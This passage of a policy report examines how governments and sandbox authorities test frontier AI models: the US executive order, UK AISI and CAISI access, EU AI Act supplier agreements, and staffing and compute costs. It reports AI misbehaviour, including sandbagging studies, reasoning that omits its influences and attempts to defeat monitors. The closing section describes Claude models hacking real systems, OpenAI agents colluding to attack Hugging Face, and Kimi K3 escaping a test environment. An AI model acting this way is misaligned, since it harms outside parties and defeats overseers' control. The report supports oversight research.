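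Some of this work now goes beyond a single test before launch. In November 2025 the institute described tests of whether several of Anthropic's Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, behaved as intended. In July 2026 it reported on attempts to defeat the monitoring systems that developers use internally. Developers can't get this kind of help by submitting a finished model for two weeks, so they need a continuing relationship with the institute.

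UK AISI says it tests models before release to improve the government's understanding of AI's risks and to help leading developers make their systems more secure. These aims usually fit together, but they can conflict. An institute that depends on developers for access has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, even when the public would benefit from hearing more.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump ordered a separate American process on 2 June 2026, only for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the process in consultation with other agencies.

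The agencies had to create a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well models can carry out cyber operations. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials. The government may share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not know in advance where the threshold is or how close its model is to it.

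Under the order, a developer can choose to ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can also choose to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help select those partners. These partners use the model early, partly to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure. The order also calls for protecting the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.

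The order counts the 30 days back from release to trusted partners, who may have the model before the public does, though news reports often describe the period as a review before public release. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still be within the terms of the order. Even the full period would leave little time to repair and retest a model if the testers needed several weeks for expert red teaming. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists too short a review as a possible gap, along with developers declining to take part and criteria that cover too few models.

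The choice of the NSA is also controversial. The agency has expertise in cyberattacks, and its involvement makes it easier to use secret information in the tests. But lawyers at Ropes & Gray warn that foreign developers might raise security concerns at home if they gave their models to an intelligence agency. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends that federally funded research centres check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. This seems a sensible compromise, since the researchers could check the work without making the tests public.

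CAISI has only an indirect role under the order, which requires the agencies to consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, but does not mention the centre. CAISI's own agreements remain important because the order leaves out biological and chemical risks. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model.

Under its final clause, Section 3 does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models, so the government can't use the section to stop a developer that refuses a test. The government keeps its powers under other laws, however, and officials soon began using some of them.

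### The framework of August 2026

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The government had not published it by 10 September. The benchmark and the threshold are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

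The fullest public account is *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. On 4 August, representatives of more than ten American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, met the Office of the National Cyber Director to go through the document. They discussed whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, so the document may not have been final. The national cyber director and the treasury and commerce secretaries shared the lead.

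Government advisers also told the companies that, for now, the tests would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This omission is significant because a developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The best argument for leaving open models out is that they are less capable than closed ones. UK AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. That lag gives defenders some warning, but it is shorter than the six to ten months seen through most of 2025.

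It isn't publicly clear which companies have agreed to submit models under the framework, since attending a meeting didn't commit them to anything. CAISI's five agreements remain the best public evidence of which developers accept testing by the US government. On 30 September, six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed a joint commitment with the White House that focused on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the commitment is only "morally binding".

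### What developers get in place of legal relief

None of these arrangements suspends a rule for the developer, so it must have other reasons to take part. The strongest is probably access to government expertise. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) singles out governments' knowledge of cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. A large AI company can hire excellent security researchers, but it can't easily learn what intelligence agencies know about hostile states and their methods. Government testers can use that knowledge to design a test and tell the company where its safeguards failed, without necessarily revealing everything the test was based on. Anthropic changed its defences after such tests.

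Developers have an obvious interest in saying their own models are safe, so an independent test also gives customers and politicians more reason to believe them. This benefit is limited because the institutes refuse to endorse models. A company could honestly say that UK AISI had tested its model, but not that UK AISI had approved it.

The developer also gains goodwill with a government that may later regulate it or buy its products. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI calls for a single national system that includes federal testing by a strengthened CAISI. A company that hopes to deal with one federal tester instead of many state regulators has good reason to help that tester succeed.

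The developer has to weigh these benefits against possible leaks, delays, and awkward questions about how it built and trained the model. If the risks seem too great, it can decline the test or supply the model so late that testers have little time. It has no legal relief to lose by declining, unlike a company that leaves Utah's sandbox and must obey the ordinary rules again.

In the United States, however, refusal may be harder than it looks. In June 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. According to 高, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the framework as a "soft compliance" system in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that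 a model threatens national security. Developers might therefore cooperate with a voluntary test partly to avoid harsher government action.

UK AISI has much less leverage over American companies. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of the institute's pre-release testing, even though the two had worked closely for years. The institute's researchers could still find weaknesses later, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before anyone outside the company used the model.

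## Who gets access to the model, and how deep it goes

A developer that agrees to a test still decides how much access to give testers. It might offer only a customer account, or it might supply a special version of the model, access to its internal workings, or its own test records. Even very skilled testers can't make up for access that is too limited.

In 2022, AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane introduced the term "structured access" for arrangements in which a developer lets outsiders use a model in controlled ways without giving them a copy. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines which kinds of access particular research questions require, and proposes special research interfaces that would offer more access than the commercial ones. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues,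 2024) argues that auditors who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs will miss failures and struggle to explain the ones they find.

### What each level of access reveals

Testing through an ordinary account on the public product is possible only after release. A tester can find out whether a member of the public could get dangerous instructions from the product today, but can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter. This matters because an attacker who gets past the filter faces only the model's own refusals. Results are also hard to repeat, since the company can change the product overnight.

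A developer interface lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Testers can write their own instructions, choose a version and repeat a question thousands of times, which is enough to measure many capabilities. The model still has its safeguards, however, so if it completes only 2% of harmful tasks, testers can't tell from the score whether it is unable to do the rest or is refusing to.

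Testers can settle the question with a version whose safeguards the developer has reduced or removed. If that version completes 60% of the same tasks, the safeguards are providing nearly all the protection, and the testers need to know how easily someone could defeat them. CAISI often receives such versions. In 2025, when UK AISI was testing the protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI supplied models without guardrails along with unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and access to its safety-monitoring models, according to CyberScoop. The testers could therefore study both the models' underlying ability and the defences an attacker would have to get past.

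Removing safeguards makes testing more dangerous. UK AISI had disabled some cyber safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before its test agents took action against real people. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute listed the disabled safeguards among five factors that may have contributed. A body that asks for this level of access therefore needs secure facilities for the testing.

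Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. A tester who can read all of it can see whether a model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill, mistyped a command or decided not to try. But models don't reliably write down what influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the right answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. A suspicious passage in the reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but a tester can't conclude much from finding none.

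A still deeper level of access includes the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Testers can use these to search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards, or to look for internal signs that its outputs are deceptive. They can also retrain the model to bring out abilities it doesn't otherwise show.

UK AISI tried some of these methods in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and a second team tried to identify them. Methods that relied only on inputs and outputs failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Training a model on a single correct demonstration recovered the hidden ability, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so the second team still couldn't reliably tell sandbagging models from honest ones. These results support the argument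 for deeper access, but they also suggest that Casper and colleagues' remedy would leave some questions open.

A tester who has the model's weights still doesn't know how the developer made it. Training records can show whether the test questions were in the training data, and the developer's own test results can show how earlier versions behaved. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American testers documentation, non-public tools and details of their safeguards as well as models, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The developer chooses which records to hand over, which limits their value, but they are becoming more important. The AI Security Institute warned in October 2026 that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development, and a tester who receives only a finished model will learn little about that period.

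Developers have good reasons to limit access, because anyone who copied the weights could run the model without safeguards, and training records contain trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises or run analyses through an interface that never releases the weights. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that as models become more sophisticated, outside evaluators will need more access to help developers find weaknesses such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

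### A medical-advice app in a sandbox

Suppose a start-up brings a sandbox authority an app that answers patients' questions about their symptoms. The start-up rents another company's frontier model through an API and adds its own instructions, a library of medical guidelines and a rule that sends urgent cases to a doctor.

The authority can examine everything the start-up has made. It can have doctors mark the app's answers to invented cases, read the app's instructions, and check whether the guidelines are up to date. It can count how often the app fails to recognise an emergency. With the data protection authority's help, it can look at who uses the app and what happens to their health data. It can also ask the start-up to remove the instructions one at a time to find out which one prevents a particular error.

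The authority can't examine the model in the same way, because it relies on the start-up, which has only a paying customer's access. Neither the authority nor the start-up can switch off the supplier's safeguards or inspect the training data. If the app gets 95% of published medical exam questions right, the authority can't check whether those questions were in the training data. It can write new questions, which would give a fairer score but wouldn't explain the errors. It also can't examine an unreleased successor, even if the supplier plans to move its customers to that model before the trial ends.

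Most of these gaps in access are tolerable for judging medical advice. Patients will use the app with the supplier's safeguards switched on, so testing a version without them would reveal little about the advice patients receive. The lack of access to the model's successor is a more serious problem, because patients may soon be using it.

The same access would not be enough to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The authority would mostly see refusals, and could not tell whether the model lacked the ability to help. A sandbox authority can therefore do much of its own job with shallow access, but it would have to negotiate separately with the supplier to do UK AISI's job.

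### When the supplier changes the model

Six weeks into the trial, the supplier updates its model. Developers often keep old versions available, so the start-up may be able to delay switching, but the supplier decides when to retire them. Once the start-up switches, the authority's earlier results are for a product that patients no longer use.

The authority has to keep the result for each case and compare them one by one after an update, because comparing averages can miss new errors. The app might get 950 of 1,000 cases right both before and after the update, even though it now gets 30 cases wrong that it used to get right, and 30 right that it used to get wrong. If the new errors are missed heart attacks, the app has become more dangerous even though its score is the same.

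Rare errors are harder to catch. Suppose the new version gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 consultations. A test of 500 cases would have a 61% chance of missing the problem (0.999⁵⁰⁰), and the authority would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Doctors would have to mark that many answers after every update.

A more practical sandbox plan would fix the model version for as long as the supplier allows and require the start-up to report any change. After an update, the start-up would stop using the app with real patients until the app passed a shorter repeat test covering the most dangerous situations. The exit report should name the version the authority examined, because a later assessor could otherwise easily apply its findings to a different model.

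The supplier can also withdraw the model altogether, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026 after a US government directive. A sandbox authority could not have prevented this, and a start-up whose app ran on Fable 5 would have had to find another model and repeat most of its trial.

### What Article 25(4) adds

EU law may eventually give the start-up more than an ordinary customer's access. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with each company that supplies a component. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amendments of July 2026 added AI models to the list of components by name. The text that the European Parliament and Council adopted exempts many open-source components, but not general-purpose AI models, so developers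 of open models have to sign agreements too.

Such an agreement could help the medical app a lot. The supplier might agree to give three months' notice of any update, keep the old version running until the trial ends, disclose known weaknesses in the model's medical answers, and let the start-up test the next version early. The start-up could then share what it learned with the sandbox authority.

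Article 25(4) sets no minimum level of access. The two companies have to agree on what is "necessary", and a start-up with little money has little bargaining power against a frontier developer, which can offer its standard terms or refuse to supply its model for medical products. The sandbox authority is not a party to the agreement and gains no right to question the supplier.

The purpose of the agreement also limits what the start-up can ask for. The agreement is meant to help the start-up meet the high-risk requirements, including those on the app's accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A supplier could reasonably refuse to hand over a version of the model without safeguards, because the start-up doesn't need one to show that its app gives sound medical advice.

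The timing is also awkward, because the duty will apply to AI in medical devices only from 2 August 2028, a year after the deadline for opening national sandboxes. Before then, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection. In those cases it can limit some of the Act's obligations, including those in Article 25.

The duty also covers the app only if it is high-risk. A medical product is generally high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. A start-up might enter the sandbox to find out whether its app is a medical device, which was the question in Numan's British trial. It would then begin the trial without knowing whether its supplier had to sign an agreement.

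Article 25(2) is more explicit about testing. It applies, for example, when one company turns another's general chatbot into a high-risk medical system. The original provider must then share documentation and known failure modes, and offer "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and a cautious developer would probably do so in its terms of service.

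The AI Office can demand access to general-purpose models, but national sandbox authorities have no such power of their own. They would normally supervise the medical app even if the frontier developer had made it, because the amended Act does not give the AI Office exclusive authority over AI in medical devices.

Article 25(4) is probably most useful to a sandbox authority as a bargaining tool. The authority could refuse to let real patients use the app until the start-up had an agreement with the supplier covering updates and withdrawals. That would give the supplier a commercial reason to offer better terms, although it may not bother for one small customer.

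### How UK AISI lost its early access

Testing institutes get much deeper access than a start-up could negotiate, but the British institute, UK AISI, has no legal right to it. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American bodies did get access. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency an older model, Mythos 5.

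The decision led to fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). But on 9 September Anthropic promised to give "wide-ranging access" to another outside institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI.

A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

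In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reports that both companies declined to comment, but Anthropic had said in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the request had been made, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. The White House did not reply to Bloomberg's questions.

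The request became public two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic declined to submit a model to UK AISI. Neither company confirmed that it had held back the September models, so Mythos 5.1 is the clearer case.

The American argument has some force, because a model that is good at finding software weaknesses could help attackers, and any government would want to repair its own networks first. But UK AISI tests models for an allied government and has years of experience with unreleased ones. Giving its researchers access seems unlikely to endanger American systems as much as releasing the model to a group of companies would.

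Even a short wait can severely limit a pre-deployment test. If a developer finishes a model three weeks before launch and the American agencies use the first two weeks, UK AISI has one week left. It could run its automated tests, but it would have little time to investigate a worrying result, and the developer would have almost no time to fix anything.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the change, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that UK AISI would keep its early access. Narayan was "very confident" that it could test the latest models but more careful about how long the arrangement would last, telling Bloomberg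 that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about that (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1, the disruption lasted 40 days. They conclude that UK AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted, and they want it to do more work that doesn't depend on early access, such as helping British testing firms grow. This seems sensible, but those firms would also need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

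Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain would need legislation to compel companies to share their models. Parliament could, for instance, make early access a condition of selling a model in Britain. This would protect UK AISI if a developer changed its mind, but it would offer less protection against the US government. The September request was not binding, but earlier in 2026, according to Bloomberg, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If it did so again, a British law could not get the model to British testers, even by keeping it off the British market.

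## Technical staff, money and computing power

A legal right to early access would be of little use to a government body without staff who could test the model. UK AISI reports on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, and priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. The computing figure is the value of machines the institute shares with other researchers, not money it can spend.

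The institute's funding is likely to grow. The government's multi-year Spending Review of June 2025 set aside £240 million for it, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October 2026 ministers promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. CAISI could spend the loan over two years, so half of it brought its 2026 funding to about $15 million.

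CAISI doesn't publish its headcount, but Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. If Transformer's staff and funding ratios are both right, UK AISI has less than twice as much money per employee as CAISI, so the gap between them is mostly one of size. CAISI can make up some of that gap by borrowing from the rest of the government, including classified facilities where it can test models, as Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports.

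Sandbox authorities are harder to compare because the sandbox team is usually a small part of a regulator that does many other things. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has about 5,000 staff, but nearly all of them supervise banks, insurers and other financial firms. Norway's data protection authority has fewer than 100 people for all its work, including its sandbox. Utah's AI office is a small unit inside the state's Department of Commerce.

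| Body | Staff | Annual funding | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff (UK AISI, 2026) | £66 million (UK AISI, 2026) | Priority access to public programmes worth over £1.5 billion |
| CAISI | Not published; less than a third of UK AISI's (Transformer, July 2026) | $10 million, plus a temporary loan (ABC News, November 2026; Transformer) | Classified government facilities for some tests (Nextgov, May 2026) |
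| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and economists | Part of the European Commission's wider budget | Outside contractors for some evaluations |
| FCA | About 5,000 in 2025, for the whole regulator | More than £700 million, for the whole regulator | Nvidia computing for sandbox participants |

The FCA's budget is several times UK AISI's, but it would struggle to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities because it hires people for different work.

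### The skills each job needs

A frontier test depends heavily on machine-learning engineers, who connect the model to its tools, keep thousands of attempts running, and work out whether a failure comes from the model or the testing software. CAISI's careers page, published by NIST, also lists software engineers, cybersecurity and biological security experts, and experienced measurement scientists. The measurement scientists can judge whether solving four more challenges than an older model is a meaningful difference.

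Cyber specialists write the hacking tasks and judge how closely a solved task resembles a real attack. Biologists do the same for questions about pathogens, and some need security clearance. A biologist who knows where inexperienced people usually fail can write a much better test, but that knowledge may be classified, and the test results may be too.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that estimated what CAISI's duties would cost, points out that these experts may also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether the model solved a problem properly, found a solution by brute force, or failed because the question itself was wrong. A language model can do some of this reading, but a person still has to decide what a strange result means.

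A sandbox authority needs a different team. For the recruitment start-up, it needs a lawyer who can explain what "human oversight" requires and someone who knows how recruiters use a ranked list. For the medical-advice app, it needs doctors to assess the answers and data protection staff to track what happens to patients' records. Existing regulators already employ many of these people. UK AISI could not take over this work because its engineers, though excellent, have no particular expertise in when a wellness app becomes a medical device.

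The sandbox team still needs at least one good engineer. Suppose the medical start-up reports that its app gets 97% of emergency cases right. An engineer might notice that the company used the same cases to write the app's instructions, which makes the score too high, or that it tested an older version of the model. A lawyer or doctor could easily miss both problems. One engineer could check a company's tests like this, but couldn't build and run cyber evaluations on the underlying model.

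### Pay, hiring and departures

IFP's cost model uses a salary of $195,200 per employee, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. Benefits and other costs bring the total to about $350,000. Senior researchers would need more than that scale allows, and IFP suggests using existing special pay rules for scientists. Even so, a frontier developer can offer a leading researcher several times as much, often partly in shares.

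UK AISI has recruited well from industry. Its chief technology officer previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. These people probably joined for reasons other than pay, such as the chance to influence governments or examine models from several competing companies.

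Hiring from developers is useful but can create a conflict of interest, because a tester may have friends at the company whose model they are testing, or own shares in it. It can also cause political trouble. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns started as CAISI's director. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Refusing to hire anyone from a frontier developer would avoid some of these problems, but it would also exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

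*Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months without a public explanation. The White House's plan to take three of CAISI's senior officials would matter less at a body with hundreds of staff, but CAISI's teams are small, so losing one experienced person can leave nobody who fully understands a particular test.

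CAISI also limits its hiring pool by requiring US citizenship and generally having staff work in person in Washington or San Francisco. Many AI researchers in the United States come from other countries. The citizenship rule makes sense for classified work but is harder to justify for an engineer who maintains open testing software.

The rest of NIST has been shrinking, which makes it harder for CAISI to borrow staff. CyberScoop reported that Kevin Stine, director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, said NIST had lost more than 700 positions since President Trump returned to office. Stine's laboratory lost about 89 people in a year, nearly a quarter of its staff, leaving 289.

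The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million for the 2027 financial year, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The request would also pay for 34 new posts on NIST's AI work. A bill in the House would authorise $20 million, and a draft of a larger bill proposed $100 million.

IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and $84 million to carry out all its duties. Under IFP's assumptions about pay and overheads, $26 million would pay for nearly 60 people and $84 million for about 185. The estimate also covers international standards and monitoring foreign AI, so a body that only tested models could cost less.

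The lower figure is a useful guide to what sandbox authorities would need to test frontier models themselves. If each of the EU's 27 member states built a team of that size at American prices, the teams would cost about $700 million a year and employ more than 1,500 people in total. European salaries would reduce the cost, but the authorities would still have to find that many specialists. Most of the teams would also repeat the same tests on the same few models.

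### What the computing costs

Developers usually charge for model use by the token. Suppose a testing institute gives a model 100 hacking tasks and ten attempts at each, with 2 million tokens per attempt. The 1,000 attempts use 2 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the test costs $20,000, about as much as one of IFP's employees costs for three weeks.

Longer attempts can make the test much more expensive. UK AISI reports that no model completed the simulated corporate takeover with a limit below 30 million tokens. The institute estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's.

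Actual prices can be far below $10 per million tokens. UK AISI reported that in its study with Irregular, which limited each attempt to 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. An attempt that used all 50 million tokens therefore cost less than $1.20 per million. One likely reason is that an agent keeps rereading its earlier work, and developers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed.

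The next table uses both prices for the same 1,000 attempts, assuming that each one uses its full allowance.

| Tokens per attempt | Total tokens | Cost at $10 per million | Cost at $1.20 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 2 billion | $20,000 | $2,400 |
| 50 million | 50 billion | $500,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | $10 million | $1.2 million |

In practice many attempts end early, when the model succeeds or gives up. At UK AISI's average of $10 per attempt, 1,000 attempts with a 50-million-token limit would cost about $10,000, so even CAISI could afford ordinary cyber tests. The week-long tasks in the last row are much more expensive, and a tester would probably use fewer of them, perhaps ten tasks with three attempts each. At $10 per million tokens, that would cut the bill from $10 million to $300,000, but 30 attempts give a much less precise result than 1,000.

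The institute also has to repeat tests. It might run the same tasks on two older models for comparison, then run everything again after fixing a fault in its software, which would raise the cost of a $20,000 test to $120,000. UK AISI is trying to use cheaper, shorter attempts to forecast how a model would perform with a large allowance. Reliable forecasts could save a lot of money, though a tester would still want some long attempts on any model that seemed close to a dangerous threshold.

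### What the experts cost

Expert work costs more than most automated tests. At IFP's rate of $350,000 a year, one specialist costs about $1,500 per working day. Ten specialists who spend three weeks trying to misuse a model would cost about $230,000, more than eleven times the original $20,000.

A human uplift study can cost even more. In an illustrative case, an institute might pay 100 volunteers $1,000 each and give half of them the model. Four researchers would spend three months designing the study, supervising the volunteers and marking their work. The volunteers would cost $100,000 and the researchers $350,000, not including laboratory space or security.

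The difference is even greater in a sandbox. To catch a one-in-1,000 error in the medical-advice app, the authority needed about 3,000 test cases. If each case uses 5,000 tokens, the model's answers cost $150 at $10 per million tokens. If a doctor takes three minutes to mark each answer, the marking takes 150 hours and costs $15,000 at $100 an hour, 100 times as much as the computing.

### Who pays

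Taxpayers fund the staff of testing institutes and public sandbox authorities. A start-up in an EU sandbox generally takes part for free but still has to pay its own engineers and the company that supplies its model. The medical start-up could afford $150 for an extra round of tests, but might object if the authority asked it to pay $15,000 for doctors after each update. The sandbox plan should therefore set out, before the trial begins, who pays for repeat tests.

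Frontier developers can also cover some of a government's computing costs. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in model credits to a new British biosecurity programme, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The offer did not cover UK AISI's tests. Credits cost a developer less than their face value because the developer is giving away use of its own computers.

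If an institute relied on free credits from developers for testing, a developer could reduce them after an embarrassing report, or offer too few for long attempts that might reveal a dangerous ability. It would be safer for governments to pay at an agreed rate, or for every developer to provide a fixed amount under terms it couldn't change after seeing the results.

### Whether people or computing power run out first

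Most tests today are limited more by staff than by computing power. IFP budgets for computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or about $5.7 million for a fully funded CAISI. That would pay for 285 of the illustrative $20,000 tests a year, but CAISI would need many more engineers to design them and interpret the results.

An institute can also add computing power much faster than expertise. It can rent more computers in a day, but may need months to recruit a biologist and get them a security clearance. If a developer supplies a model three weeks before launch, the institute has to test it with the staff it already has.

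Testers usually run closed models on the developer's computers, but they have to provide their own for open-weight models, the largest of which need expensive specialised chips. Retraining a model to look for hidden abilities also takes more computing power than asking it questions. UK AISI's priority access to supercomputers is an advantage for this kind of work.

Computing power could also become the main limit on testing as models improve. UK AISI's earlier research found that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost a sixfold increase each year. If that trend continued, the hardest tasks would need roughly 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year, based on the institute's estimates of how token use grows with task length. Cheaper tokens and more efficient models would offset some of this, so spending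 would not necessarily grow as quickly.

AI may relieve the shortage of engineers. In July 2026 UK AISI described using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. Models that can write and check the software used for testing should let a small team do more. The team then has to make sure the model under test isn't influencing its own evaluation.

### Borrowed capacity

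In June 2025 the FCA announced a "Supercharged Sandbox", in which financial firms can experiment with AI using computing power and software from the chipmaker Nvidia. Small firms can use it to try ideas they couldn't afford to test alone. The sandbox doesn't equip the FCA to test frontier models, because the firms use the computers to develop financial products and the FCA still lacks a biosecurity or cyber-evaluation team.

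The EU has a larger network. By October 2025 it had selected 19 "AI factories", centres that give companies and researchers access to supercomputers and technical help. It also funds testing and experimentation facilities for health care, manufacturing, farming and food, and cities. A sandbox authority could send the medical-advice app to the health care facility and have its specialists check how the app handles realistic patient records. Using the facility this way is probably the best solution for a small country that receives only a few medical applications a year.

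Neither network solves the problem of access to closed frontier models, because their developers will rarely hand over the weights. Public computers are much more useful for work on open-weight models and for researchers' own experiments. UK AISI can use Britain's public computing programme, the AI Research Resource. Britain is expanding it twentyfold, which should help with both kinds of work.

Governments can also bring in outside help. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids worth about €9 million for help evaluating general-purpose models, including their biological and cyber risks. IFP suggests that CAISI could temporarily take on staff from other agencies or sell evaluations to those agencies, but considers these stopgaps inadequate even for its $26 million version of the centre.

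CAISI has also shared the work of building tests with industry. In October 2026 Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, published DualChem, a set of tests for chemical risks that it produced through a partnership with CAISI. DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

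The arrangement has a weakness, because Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. CAISI would therefore need its own chemists to check the questions and decide which ones to keep secret. Borrowing works best for a body that already knows enough to judge what it receives, so UK AISI or CAISI would gain more from it than an authority with no technical staff.

### Keeping the test contained

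A body that tests a model's hacking ability also has to stop the model from attacking anyone. Several of the best-equipped organisations failed to do this in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. They discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued their tasks.

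In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

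The problem also affects models from outside the United States. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Department in August that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a testing environment that month. In the letter, Khanna (2026) also cited the joint British and American evaluation, which found that Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

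These failures had different causes, so no single precaution would have prevented them all. Checking the network settings might have stopped the Anthropic incidents. It would not have been enough at UK AISI, where researchers had deliberately given their agents internet access and some of the agents then took action against real people. OpenAI had to prevent the agents from coordinating with one another as well as separate them from the outside world.

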